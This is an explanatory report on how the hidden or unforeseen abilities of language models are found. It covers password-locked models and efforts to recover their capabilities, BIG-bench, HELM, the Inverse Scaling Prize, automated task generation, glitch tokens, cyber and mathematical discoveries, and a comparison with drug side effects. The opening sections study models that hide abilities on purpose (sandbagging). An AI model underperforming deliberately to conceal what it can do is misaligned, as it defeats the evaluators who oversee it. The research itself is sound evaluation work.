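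Developers can also leave a safety margin by setting a low pass mark. Davidson and colleagues describe a 2023 Anthropic rule that counted a task as passed if the model succeeded 10 percent of the time, and counted a capability threshold as reached once the model passed half the tasks. A model with a 10 percent success rate on a task has an 88 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 20 independent attempts.

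### How planted abilities may differ from undiscovered ones

A locked model can follow the simple rule of doing well when the password is present and badly when it isn't. The editing experiments support this. When Le, Tan and Williams-King gradually moved one model's internal state from its locked to its unlocked value, accuracy stayed low for more than half the way and then rose sharply, as if a switch had been flipped. An ability that nobody has found may not be controlled by such a switch. Greenblatt and colleagues add that they had trained most of their models to be good at the same tasks they then locked, which may have made the abilities unusually easy to recover.

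The way researchers plant an ability also affects how hard it is to find. In an experiment with very small models, Greenblatt and colleagues needed two to four times as many examples to unlock models locked from the start of training as to unlock models locked afterwards. *How to train your model organism* (2026) found a similar effect for planted behaviours. When a model had a hidden rule about brand and price, a method for reading its internal activity recovered only the price part in four of five runs on one version of the model, but both parts in four of five runs on a retrained version.

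Some differences make planted abilities harder to find. Greenblatt and colleagues trained their MMLU models to keep answering badly even after a correct worked example, whereas nobody had trained GPT-3 to do the same after the sentence that brought out its reasoning. But in all these experiments, the testers knew which task to try. They could fine-tune on a correct program because they suspected a hidden ability to program. If an ability exceeds what people can do, testers who suspect it may still have no correct example to train on.

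## Collaborative benchmarks built to find out what models can do

The testers who recovered hidden abilities from locked models knew which task to try. When nobody knows that, it makes sense to ask many people for tasks. In 2020 Ethan Dyer and others at Google Research expected large language models to have big effects but didn't know what they would be, so they invited other researchers to contribute hard, varied tests. According to Quanta Magazine's *The Unpredictable Abilities Emerging From Large AI Models* (2023), they especially wanted examples of abilities that were completely absent in small models but appeared suddenly in larger ones. They called the project the Beyond the Imitation Game benchmark, or BIG-bench, after Alan Turing's test of whether a computer can pass for a person in conversation.

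### An open call for tasks

Anyone could propose a task for BIG-bench on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for BIG-bench* explains that each task went through a review and then a "meta-review", and that contributors had to describe where their data came from. According to *Toward Next-Gen Language Models*, the organisers had ten criteria, including that a task had to make sense to people, be too hard for current models, and not be solvable by "memorizing the internet". When Srivastava and colleagues published the first results in June 2022, BIG-bench had 204 tasks by 444 authors from 132 institutions, as Synced's *444 Authors From 132 Institutions Release BIG-bench* (2022) reports. The number of authors later reached 450.

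Most of the tasks are lists of questions with reference answers. The rest are small programs, some of which query a model over several turns. One of the best-known tasks is to name the film that a row of emojis describes, such as a boy, a pair of glasses and a lightning bolt for *Harry Potter*. Another is to find the checkmating move in a chess position given as text. In a third, one copy of a model tries to persuade other copies that a statement is true.

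When asked to name the film represented by a row of emojis, the simplest models gave nonsensical answers, including one that kept repeating that the film was about "a man who is a man". Mid-sized models guessed *The Emoji Movie*, and the most complex model correctly answered *Finding Nemo*. "Despite trying to expect surprises, I'm surprised," Dyer told Quanta Magazine.

### Models against people

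The organisers tested GPT-3, PaLM and a family of Google models called BIG-G, in sizes from millions to hundreds of billions of weights. A team of people did the same tasks and could search the web.

No model beat the best person on any task, but some beat the average person. On multiple-choice questions about Hindu mythology, the best model scored about 76 percent, compared with 61 for the average person, 100 for the best person and 25 for guessing. Size helped less than one might expect. With three worked examples in the prompt, BIG-G's average score on multiple-choice tasks rose from nearly 33 percent with a few million weights to about 42 percent with more than 100 billion.

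These scores understate what the models could do. With step-by-step prompting, Codex soon beat the average human rater on 17 of 23 tasks where models had scored below that level. The answer keys are also less certain than they look. *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (2025) had people answer questions from several of the tasks. On irony, dark humour and reasoning about fantasy worlds, they agreed with the official answer 73 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. A model that scores high on dark humour may mostly be matching one contributor's judgement of what counts as a joke.

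The organisers also measured calibration. A well-calibrated model is right about 70 percent of the time when it gives its answers a 70 percent probability. *Artificial Scientific Discovery* (2024), a thesis by one of the contributors, reports that calibration improved with model size but remained poor.

Social bias often increased as models got larger when the context was ambiguous, but could decrease when the context was clear. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the difference. An ambiguous test compares how a model treats "The boy will grow up to be a good doctor" with how it treats the same sentence about a girl. In an unambiguous test, a woman has just won an award for her work on vaccines, and the model has to complete a sentence calling her a good or a bad doctor. The organisers found that a suitable prompt could also steer the bias.

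### Linearity and breakthroughness

To sort 204 tasks by how scores changed with size, the organisers needed numbers. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* gives the formulas for the two they introduced. Put the models in order of size and call their scores y₁, y₂ and so on. Let I be the highest score minus the lowest, with a minus sign if the highest belongs to a smaller model than the lowest does. Linearity and breakthroughness are then

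$$L = \frac{I}{\sqrt{\text{mean of } (y_{i+1}-y_i)^2}}, \qquad B = \frac{I}{\sqrt{\text{median of } (y_{i+1}-y_i)^2}}.$$

Here are two made-up curves, each with six models that go from 10 to 60 percent:

| Scores | Steps between models | Linearity | Breakthroughness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60 | 10, 10, 10, 10, 10 | 5 | 5 |
| 10, 11, 12, 13, 14, 60 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 46 | 2.4 | 50 |

The single large step in the second curve greatly raises the mean, which lowers linearity. The median stays at 1, so breakthroughness is ten times as high as for the first curve.

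Both measures are crude. Linearity can't exceed the number of steps, so it is only comparable between curves with the same number of models. The formulas use the order of the models but not their sizes, so the jump from the GPT-3 model with 13 billion weights to the one with 175 billion counts the same as any other step and can easily produce a "breakthrough". There is also no natural cut-off. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* points out that scores of 5, 10, 20 and 90 percent have a breakthroughness of only 8.5, while Schaeffer and colleagues required more than 100 to call something emergent.

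The random seed also affects how scores improve. On a counting task in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, scores jumped sharply with one seed and rose in nearly a straight line with another.

With those reservations, the organisers found breakthroughs on about 5 percent of tasks, including unscrambling words and matching Kiswahili proverbs with English ones. Tasks that relied on knowledge or memory tended to improve gradually, while breakthroughs came on tasks with several steps or strict scoring. When Dyer's group made the emoji film task multiple choice, its jump also became more gradual, as critics of the scoring would expect. *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (2022) tracked scores on six breakthrough tasks by loss instead of model size. Those scores climbed steeply once the loss fell below about 2.1, whereas scores on 12 linear tasks rose gradually.

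The 5 percent figure applies to BIG-bench, not to abilities in general, because the organisers had asked for tasks that current models couldn't solve. This left out everything that small models already did well.

### Running the same tests the same way

The Language Model Evaluation Harness, from the research group EleutherAI, is a program for running any benchmark on any model. Its developers deliberately don't decide which benchmarks matter, so it can't reveal an ability that nobody has written a test for. But they learned a lot from three years of running it about how easily a test can miss an ability.

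Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, gave several models the same science questions in two common formats. In the first, the model rates how likely each answer is as a continuation of the question, and in the second, it sees all the answers labeled with letters and picks a letter. Mistral-7B scored 50.1 percent in the first format and 72.4 percent in the second. Falcon-7B's score fell from 40.2 percent to 25.9 percent, which is about what guessing would get, so anyone who tested it only in the second format would have seen no sign that it knew any science.

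Biderman and colleagues also describe the Key Problem. A correct answer can be worded in many ways, and the best automatic tools for recognising a correct answer are the language models being tested. Benchmark writers mostly avoid this by using multiple-choice questions, which are convenient but exclude much of what people use models for.

Stanford's HELM was planned by its researchers rather than assembled through an open call. In *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) listed the kinds of use, or scenarios, and the qualities that people might care about, then chose which combinations to test. For the core benchmark, they chose 16 scenarios and seven metrics: accuracy, calibration, robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency. They tested 98 of the 112 possible combinations. More specialised tests brought the total to 42 scenarios, and running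 30 models on them took about $38,000 in fees and 19,500 GPU hours.

Before HELM, the average model had results on 17.9 percent of the core scenarios, and some well-known models had no test in common. HELM raised the figure to 96 percent. Some of the new results would not have shown up in tests of accuracy alone. A Microsoft and Nvidia model with 530 billion weights answered 72.6 percent of questions about stories correctly, but only 38.9 percent after the researchers made small changes to the text, such as adding typos. An Anthropic model with a tenth as many weights, trained to follow instructions, was among the top three for accuracy, robustness and fairness.

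A grid helps in the search for unknown capabilities because its empty cells show what hasn't been tested. Liang and colleagues list what they left out, such as languages other than English. But the grid has no cell for a use that nobody thought to include. Liang and colleagues also gave every model the same simple prompts with five examples, which makes comparisons fair, but they acknowledge that chain of thought and other techniques would have produced stronger results.

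### A prize for getting worse

The Inverse Scaling Prize paid for tasks on which larger models do worse. McKenzie and colleagues offered up to $100,000 and received 99 submissions over two rounds. Entrants could test their ideas on GPT-3, so the organisers also ran the tasks on private models from Anthropic and DeepMind to make sure entrants hadn't just found quirks of one model family. Eleven tasks won third prizes of $5,000 each. No entry won a larger prize, mainly because none made a strong enough case that the failure would matter in the real world.

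One winning task was to copy a sentence containing the typo "prios". Small models usually copied it, and larger ones more often corrected it to "priors". Another task put "not" into ordinary questions, such as whether a beagle is not a type of dog or not a type of pigeon. Small models did about as well as random guessing, and many larger ones did worse, presumably because they knew that beagles are dogs but overlooked the "not", so a falling score can be a sign that a model has learned something.

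McKenzie and colleagues propose four causes. Larger models may repeat memorised text instead of following the instructions in the prompt, reproduce bad patterns in their training data, do an easier task that resembles the real one, or follow worked examples that are correct but misleading. Hindsight Neglect, the betting task on which GPT-4 reversed the trend, belongs to the last group. The answer keys for these tasks are reliable, since hired workers agreed with them at least 98 percent of the time.

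Reversals like GPT-4's turned out to be common. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* notes that scores on most of the winning tasks rose again in still larger models. On one task, where the prompt told models to ignore any instructions that came later, performance instead improved with size at first and then declined. The contest was a good way to find failures that standard tests had missed, but its results were a poor guide to which failures would last.

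### Humanity's Last Exam

As models improved, older benchmarks stopped distinguishing between them. Humanity's Last Exam, released in 2025, is an attempt to collect questions hard enough to remain useful. Specialists around the world contributed its 2,500 questions, which cover mathematics, the natural sciences and the humanities. Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam* explains that every question has a definite answer that a grader can check but a quick internet search won't find. In early results, models had low accuracy and poor calibration.

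In May 2026, LLM Stats' *Humanity's Last Exam* ranked Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview first with 64.7 percent. In August, Artificial Analysis ranked Claude Fable 5 first with 55.5 percent, closely followed by Claude Opus 5 with 54.9. The top score was lower in August because leaderboards differ in which models they include and how they test them. Zoom's *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools* says that people confuse scores on the full exam with scores on its text-only part, and that many leaderboards leave out models that use tools.

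The exam has stayed useful for longer than some newer tests. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems, and at the start of 2026 Claude Opus 4.5 solved less than 10 percent of its hardest tier. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports 88 percent for Fable 5 later that year. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98 percent for the model of that name, and 99.9 percent on another test, ARC-AGI-3. Researchers call a benchmark saturated when models score this close to the maximum. Two models that both score 99 percent may still differ enormously in abilities the benchmark doesn't measure.

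A perfect score on an exam of this kind also wouldn't show whether a model can solve problems that nobody has solved, because every question has a known answer. GPT-6 Astra has already helped solve previously unsolved problems in mathematics.

### Models that write tests for other models

Consulting people is slow and expensive, so some researchers have a model invent the tasks. In *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, Lu, Hu and Clune (2025) call this model the scientist and the model being tested the subject. In each round, the scientist is given some earlier tasks and writes a new kind of task, with instructions and a way to score the answer. It then compares the new task with the most similar saved tasks and discards it if it isn't "interestingly new". The subject tries each remaining task several times. The method records tasks the subject consistently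 solves as capabilities and those it consistently fails as failures.

With OpenAI's GPT-4o in both roles, 5,000 rounds produced 1,330 new tasks in 25 groups, from legal interpretation to poetry, for about ten cents each. GPT-4o solved a 17-clue logic puzzle that the researchers couldn't find online. But when asked to start with 5, add 3, multiply by 2 and subtract 4, it answered 10 instead of 12.

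People hired to check the tasks judged 92.2 percent of them clear and valid. They also judged GPT-4o's answers, so that the researchers could see how well the automatic scoring agreed with them. The agreement looks high at first:

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN} = \frac{2 \times 72.2}{2 \times 72.2 + 17.0 + 6.4} = 0.86.$$

TP is the percentage of answers that both the people and the automatic judge accepted, FP the percentage that only the judge accepted, and FN the percentage that only the people accepted. A perfect score is 1, but because people accepted nearly 79 percent of all the answers, a judge that accepted everything would have scored 0.88. The real judge accepted about four in five of the answers that people considered wrong. Some of those disagreements may be the people's mistakes, since agreement was lowest on the hardest tasks, but a claimed capability on the list still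 needs a human check.

Lu and colleagues highlight as a success GPT-4o's answer to a task that asked it to describe a solid object from three views. The front view shows a square 4 units high with a triangle 3 units high on top, which makes the object 7 units tall, but in the side view it is 5 units tall. GPT-4o described a pyramid and didn't mention the contradiction.

The results also depend on which model writes the tasks. When Claude Sonnet 3.5 wrote them for GPT-4o, 5,000 rounds produced 2,873 new tasks in 46 groups, including one to design a language for an underwater species that navigates by echo. GPT-4o's abilities hadn't changed, so the number of tasks reflects the model that wrote them more than the model being tested. When GPT-4o wrote its own tasks, about a fifth of its proposals still counted as new after 5,000 rounds, so the search was far from exhausted.

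A 2026 successor, *Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution*, also has a scientist model write families of tasks, with instructions to look for surprising abilities and for tasks that separate stronger models from weaker ones. For mathematics and programming, the scoring code must compute the correct answer itself. That should help with the lenient judge, but only on tasks where a program can calculate the answer.

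### Leaks and omissions

Publishing a benchmark lets anyone check it, but it also lets the answers get into later models' training data. BIG-bench's files contain a "canary", a distinctive string that developers can search for to exclude the files, as SourcePulse notes in *BIG-bench by google*. The canary works only if developers search for it and people who copy the questions also copy the string. OpenAI acknowledges in its GPT-4 technical report that parts of BIG-bench accidentally got into the training data, so it left the benchmark out of its results. Liang and colleagues say they have only a limited understanding of how much leaks affected HELM.

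Developers could also cheat on purpose. To study the problem, *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (2025) trained models on the test questions of all ten scenarios in HELM-lite, a smaller version of HELM. Keeping questions secret helps prevent this kind of cheating. CritPt, a set of 71 physics problems described in *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, is unpublished, and GPT-5.2 had the highest score on it, at only 11.6 percent. But outsiders found the problem with the jokes in BIG-bench by examining its answer key, which they can't do with a secret test.

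Keeping benchmark tasks secret doesn't help with abilities that nobody has written a task for. A model's results on 204 tasks, or on 1,330, can't be used to estimate how many abilities remain untested, let alone which ones, because the tasks aren't a random sample. Nobody has a list of possible abilities to sample from, and contributors submit tasks they find interesting and can score. Pollsters can estimate the views of people they didn't ask because they know roughly who is in the population and can sample from it at random.

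## Abilities found by users and developers in finished models

People also discover abilities without a benchmark, while using a finished model or examining it for some other reason. One report is enough to prove that an ability exists if others can check it. Such reports are otherwise hard to interpret, because outsiders seldom know what the training data contained, how often the model failed before it succeeded, or how much a person helped.

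Some discoveries are of abilities that no earlier model had. In others, a user finds a new use for a familiar ability, or a developer gives the model new tools, such as a way to run programs.

### A million users

In February 2023 Dario Amodei, a co-founder of Anthropic and former vice president of research at OpenAI, told a conference that "you have to deploy it to a million people" to discover some of the things a model can do (De Vynck, Lerman and Tiku 2023, *Microsoft's AI chatbot is going off the rails*, Washington Post). He was talking about GPT-3, according to a reprint of the article in The Day, *Microsoft's AI chatbot might love you or hate you*. While training the model, OpenAI had found that it could speak Italian and write Python programs, which nobody had anticipated. After the release, OpenAI learned from a user's tweet that the model could also make websites in JavaScript.

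The best-known demonstration by an outside developer came from Sharif Shameem in July 2020, about a month after OpenAI first gave outside developers access to GPT-3. Shameem's tool took a description of a web page's layout and had GPT-3 write the code for it. OpenAI already knew that GPT-3 could write Python, so the tool showed a known ability in another programming language. GPT-3 had also been trained mostly on web pages, many of which explain how to build one.

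Arithmetic supports Amodei's remark. If one user in 100,000 would think of trying a particular task, the chance that at least one user tries it is about 0.1 percent among 100 users and over 99.99 percent among a million. According to the Centre for Future Generations' *AI governance challenges part 1*, ChatGPT reached a million users within five days of its release, so this kind of discovery can happen quickly.

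However, the calculation treats a company's testers like 100 random users. Testers who suspect a dangerous ability will look for it even if hardly any user would. A user who stumbles on an ability also has to notice it and tell people. The users who led GPT-3 through arithmetic step by step that same July did both.

### Surprises and the training data

Some abilities seem less surprising once people check the training data. In April 2023 the American television programme *60 Minutes* reported that a Google model had adapted to Bengali without being trained to know it. James Manyika, a Google executive, said on the programme that with very little prompting the model could translate all of Bengali. Margaret Mitchell, a former co-leader of Google's AI ethics team, then pointed out that Google's paper on the model, PaLM, listed Bengali in the training data.

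Only 0.026 percent of PaLM's training data was Bengali, but the data totaled 780 billion tokens, so about 200 million of them were Bengali. Google had published the percentage a year before the broadcast. A spokesperson told BuzzFeed News that the model had learned only to complete sentences in Bengali and other languages, and that nobody had trained it to translate. That is a fair point, but learning to translate Bengali after seeing 200 million tokens of it is much less surprising than doing so after seeing none.

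The same check applies to answering questions in Farsi, which the Centre for Future Generations gives as an example of an ability that can appear unexpectedly. James Hendler, a computer scientist at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, gave a general version of this explanation in Communications of the ACM's *What Would the Chatbot Say?*. In his view, the training text "covered so much more than anyone really realized".

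The same article reports that Sébastien Bubeck, then at Microsoft Research, asked GPT-4 to draw a unicorn in TikZ, a language that describes pictures as lists of shapes and coordinates. GPT-4 wrote code for a crude but recognisable unicorn, although it had learned only from text. Bubeck said he nearly fell from his chair. He took the poor quality of the drawing as a sign that GPT-4 hadn't copied it from the internet.

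The unicorn drawing's poor quality is little evidence that GPT-4 didn't copy it, since the internet has plenty of bad drawings. OpenAI has never published GPT-4's training data, so outsiders can't search it for unicorns. In a better test, described in their 2023 paper on GPT-4, Bubeck's team removed the horn from the drawing's code and asked GPT-4 to put it back. GPT-4 put it on the head. To do this, it had to work out from the coordinates which shape was the head, and copying a finished unicorn wouldn't have taught it how.

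Sébastien Bubeck's team at Microsoft had access to GPT-4 before its public release. The team asked the model to draw a unicorn by writing code, and repeated the request twice over about a month while OpenAI was still refining the model. The drawings improved. Few people would have thought to test GPT-4's coding ability together with its knowledge of what animals look like, though neither was surprising on its own.

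Gaps in the training data can cause surprises too. In January 2023 Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins were studying the vectors that language models assign to tokens. GPT-2 and GPT-3 share a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens (Rumbelow and Watkins, 2023, *SolidGoldMagikarp II*). When the two researchers grouped tokens with similar vectors, the same odd strings, including "SolidGoldMagikarp", kept turning up near the centre of the whole set.

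Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) asked ChatGPT to repeat that string, and it answered "distribute". It repeated "TheNitromeFan" as "182". A version of GPT-3 responded to some of the other strings with evasions or insults. Rumbelow and Watkins tested all 50,257 tokens on GPT-3, gave ChatGPT the ones GPT-3 had failed to repeat, and found 374 problem tokens. About 133 of these produced strange behaviour, while the rest were mostly fragments such as "ysics", which ChatGPT completed to "physics".

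OpenAI had built the vocabulary from one body of text and trained the models on another. Several of the strings were usernames from a Reddit forum where people count upwards together, and each of these users had posted many thousands of numbers. Their names were common enough in the first body of text to become tokens, but so rare in the second that the models hardly learned what to do with them. Land and Bartolo report in *Fishing for Magikarp* that various other models also have such "glitch tokens".

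Any user could have typed these strings since OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019, but the fault went unexplained for almost four years. ChatGPT seemed to be fixed by 14 February 2023, within weeks of the discovery. The tokens reveal a failure more than an ability, but users found a use for them. A post titled *What are some of your favourite language model tokens?* (2023) explains that different models answer "SolidGoldMagikarp" with different wrong words, so a user can tell which model is responding.

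### What Anthropic trained Mythos to do

At the 2023 conference, Amodei also worried about making a model that was very good at cyberattacks "and not even know that I've made that". Three years later, Amodei's company, Anthropic, made a model that was very good at finding security flaws, but the company knew this before release. On 7 April 2026, its *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities in a few weeks, nearly all without human steering. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic decided against a general release and gave the model to selected organisations so they could repair their software.

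Anthropic described the skill as "a result of its strong agentic coding and reasoning skills". ("Agentic" means the model works through long tasks by itself, typically with software tools.) Its security testers published a more detailed post the same day. The investor Tomasz Tunguz quotes them as writing, "We did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these capabilities." They attributed the skill to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy.

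This explanation is plausible, because a security flaw is a kind of programming mistake and programmers spend much of their time finding mistakes. But the word "explicitly" leaves open the possibility that Anthropic included security problems among the model's coding exercises without planning to teach it to find vulnerabilities. Outsiders can't check, because they don't have the list of exercises.

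Other accounts soon dropped the caveat. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, states that Anthropic "didn't train" the model on security-related tasks, which is a stronger claim than Anthropic's own. T3-CIDERS (2026), a training programme at Old Dominion University, introduced the testers' post as one about a model "honed to excel" at such tasks, which is nearly the opposite. Using a case like this as evidence therefore requires checking the developer's original statement.

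The ability wasn't new either, but how good the model had become at it was a surprise. The UK AI Security Institute had tracked AI systems' cyber skills since 2023 with increasingly hard tests. It called the model a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly, in an evaluation that OODA Loop's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reproduces in part. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* (2026) points to sophisticated cyber skills in models from 2025 and a notable jump with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

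Some sceptics thought Anthropic had exaggerated even that. According to Epoch AI's review of the public evidence, they argued that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests. If so, Mythos was less exceptional than it sounded, but Anthropic's explanation that the skill came from general improvements becomes somewhat more likely, since similar improvements at another company would probably produce the same skill. Alternatively, both companies may have trained for it.

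### Napoleon's letter and other ciphers

On 30 September 2026, Carter Church, an engineer at the security company SentinelOne, announced that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had deciphered an 1809 letter from Napoleon's stepson Eugène to Marshal Marmont. Live Science's *AI decodes 217-year-old secret letter ordered by Napoleon* reports that Church gave the model one prompt and one image, and had the solution six hours later. The image was a blurry reproduction from a 1969 army journal, according to The News International's *AI decodes Napoleon's cipher after 217 years in 6 hours* (2026). GPT-6 Astra both transcribed the marks and broke the code, tasks that different specialists usually do.

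Church called the solution "mechanically testable", because a wrong key would almost certainly produce nonsense. A calculation that goes back to the mathematician Claude Shannon shows why. A cipher that replaces each letter of the alphabet with another has 26! possible keys, or about 4 × 10²⁶. Most strings of letters aren't sensible English, so each further letter of the message leaves only about one wrong key in nine that still gives a sensible text (more exactly, one in $2^{3.2}$). After 28 letters, the expected number of wrong keys left is

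$$\frac{26!}{2^{3.2 \times 28}} \approx 0.4.$$

The letter to Marmont used numbers and symbols as well as letters. This allows many more possible keys, so a solver needs a longer message to be sure of the solution. The letter was two dozen lines long, which is enough for a reader to check the solution without trusting Church or OpenAI.

In The Straits Times' *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (2026), a story from the news agency AFP, Church explains that historians leave many such ciphers unattended because they have more important problems. The 217 years are therefore a poor measure of how hard this cipher was. Traditional methods might have taken weeks. Church, who had to learn "very little" about codebreaking, thinks AI mostly contributes persistence. Researchers were already developing specialised AI for ciphers, so general-purpose models made a known use of AI available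 to people without the expertise.

Other users solved dozens more ciphers that autumn, some with Anthropic's models. Satoshi Tomokiyo, a Japanese patent engineer who keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers and checked Church's solution, told AFP that people using AI had solved most of the list since mid-September. This is much better evidence than one famous letter, because Tomokiyo had listed the ciphers before the new models came out and the unsolved ones stay on the list. He expects some to remain unsolved for years because there is too little relevant data.

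### A faster algorithm for 3-SAT

A 3-SAT problem is a list of conditions on n yes-or-no variables. Each condition involves up to three variables, such as "A or B or not C", and the task is to find out whether any choice of values meets all the conditions. Trying every choice takes up to $2^n$ attempts, about $10^{30}$ for 100 variables. Faster methods existed, but researchers had conjectured in 1999 that the time must always grow exponentially in the worst case. Cook (2026), in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, gives a short introduction to this conjecture. In symbols, it held that for some constant δ greater than zero, no algorithm could beat

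$$2^{\delta n}.$$

On 27 October 2026, Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* refuted the exponential time hypothesis. Here n is the number of variables, and o(n) stands for an exponent whose ratio to n approaches zero as n grows. For example, an exponent of √n would reduce $2^{10{,}000}$ steps to $2^{100}$ for 10,000 variables, though the paper's exponent may be different. The algorithm also counts how many choices of values meet all the conditions, which is a harder problem.

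An internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October without human input. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026) reports in *计算机领域天塌了！两大巨头同日宣布：世纪猜想ETH被证伪* that OpenAI announced its own refutation of ETH at almost the same time.

The proof is written so that the program Lean can check it line by line, which lets outsiders confirm the theorem without trusting Anthropic. They still depend on Anthropic for the claim that no person helped, because Lean can't check how the model arrived at the proof. They also depend on the company for its account of how Mythos learned to find vulnerabilities. The site that hosts the paper labels the text as primarily AI-generated and rates human understanding of it as "some parts", which is consistent with a discovery by a machine.

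Developers deliberately train models to do mathematics, so the surprise was the particular theorem rather than the ability to prove theorems. Bubeck, who had since moved to OpenAI, called the refutation the biggest surprise in 20 years. Hendler had expected otherwise in 2023, when he told Communications of the ACM, "I don't think we will see significant surprises."

### Discoveries that companies keep secret

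Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in a joint statement on 5 December 2026 that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The researchers had been testing unreleased models in the preceding months when they found the weaknesses, which lie in the underlying mathematics and have always been there. The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. The weaknesses don't affect the newer standards designed to withstand quantum computers.

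The companies restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods and the exact dates, so outsiders can't tell how long after training the discoveries came or how much of the work the researchers did themselves. Still, there is reason to take the findings seriously. Two competitors reached similar findings separately, and the US government referred to them when it urged a faster move to the newer standards. Both companies are also bringing forward their own move by several years, to the first half of 2027.

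These researchers were looking for the ability they found, unlike the user who first got GPT-3 to make a website. The companies test models' cryptographic skills before release so that defenders have time to act. As with 3-SAT, developers knew the models could do advanced mathematics but did not know which results they would reach.

Users tend to publish striking successes and forget dull ones, so public reports make surprising abilities look more dramatic than they typically are. These reports may also omit some of the most dangerous discoveries, because companies have good reason to keep those secret.

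### Estimating what remains unfound

Reported surprises, like benchmark results, are a poor guide to how many abilities remain undiscovered. The Centre for Future Generations compares testing a model to an Easter egg hunt with an unknown number of eggs. Tomokiyo's list gives something like a success rate, but only for one ability and for puzzles that people had already collected.

Egg hunters do have a way to estimate the total. Suppose that one of them finds 20 eggs and another, searching independently, finds 30, and that 10 of these are the same eggs. The second hunter has found half of the first one's eggs, so has probably found about half of all the eggs, which makes 60 in total. Biologists count fish in a lake in the same way. With $n_1$ and $n_2$ finds and m in common, the estimate is

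$$N \approx \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}.$$

Reports about AI models don't support this kind of estimate of how many discoveries remain. The method requires people to search independently, but AI researchers all try the famous problems. OpenAI and Anthropic both refuted the 3-SAT conjecture within days, which reflects the conjecture's fame more than a shortage of remaining discoveries. When people search in the same places, their finds overlap too much and the estimate comes out too low. The method also requires a full list of finds from each searcher, but the second person to discover an ability rarely reports it.

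## The comparison with drugs: off-target effects and new uses

Drug companies also discover some effects of their products only after millions of people have used them. A drug for one disease may turn out to treat another, or to damage an organ that nobody was monitoring. People who write about AI mostly use the comparison to argue about regulation, because American companies need approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before they can sell a new medicine, and no law requires the same for an AI model.

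### Why one drug has several effects

Most drugs attach to a particular protein, their target, and change what it does. Chemists pick a molecule that fits the target closely, but the body has thousands of other proteins, and the molecule may fit some of those too. In the simplest case, the share of a protein's copies that the drug occupies is

$$\frac{C}{C + K},$$

where C is the drug's concentration and K is the concentration at which it occupies half of them. Suppose K is ten times as high for a second protein as for the target. A dose that occupies 91 percent of the target then occupies 50 percent of the second protein. Ten times that dose raises the figures to 99 and 91 percent, so the extra drug hardly changes what happens at the target but does much more elsewhere.

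When a drug acts on a protein other than its intended target, pharmacologists call the results off-target effects. A drug can also have unexpected effects through its intended target, because the same protein may do different jobs in different organs.

### Sildenafil, thalidomide and rofecoxib

Sildenafil turned out to have both new uses and an off-target effect. Pfizer's chemists designed it to relax blood vessels by blocking an enzyme called PDE5, and hoped it would treat angina, the chest pain caused by a poor blood supply to the heart. In trials in the early 1990s it did little for angina, but male volunteers reported erections. The FDA approved it for erectile dysfunction in 1998, under the name Viagra, and for high blood pressure in the lungs in 2005. Both uses depend on blocking PDE5, the drug's intended target. Sildenafil can also tint people's vision blue, an off-target effect that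 comes from blocking a related enzyme in the retina. Blocking that enzyme takes about ten times the concentration needed to block PDE5. In trials, 11 percent of men on the 100-milligram dose reported changes in their sight.

The German company Grünenthal began selling thalidomide as a sedative in 1957, without knowing which protein it acted on. Pregnant women took it for morning sickness, and more than 10,000 babies had malformed limbs or other defects. Grünenthal withdrew it in November 1961. Three years later Jacob Sheskin, a doctor in Jerusalem, gave thalidomide to a leprosy patient who couldn't sleep, and the patient's painful skin inflammation cleared up. The FDA approved the drug for this condition in 1998 and for multiple myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow, in 2006. Researchers in Japan didn't identify the protein it attaches to, cereblon, until 2010. When thalidomide is attached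 to cereblon, cells destroy other proteins, and this seems to cause both the birth defects and the effect on cancer.

Rofecoxib, which Merck sold as Vioxx, was developed to avoid a known side effect of older painkillers. Drugs such as ibuprofen block two similar enzymes, COX-1 and COX-2, and blocking COX-1 can make the stomach bleed. Rofecoxib mostly blocks COX-2. The FDA approved it in May 1999. In a trial of 8,076 patients published the next year, it caused fewer serious stomach problems than naproxen, an older painkiller, but 0.4 percent of patients taking it had heart attacks, compared with 0.1 percent on naproxen. Merck attributed the difference to naproxen protecting the heart. In a later trial of 2,586 people, 46 of those on rofecoxib had heart attacks, strokes or similar events, compared with 26 of those on a placebo. Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004. FDA scientist David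 Graham and colleagues estimated that it had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. COX-2 also helps prevent blood clots, so this harm, too, probably came from blocking the intended target.

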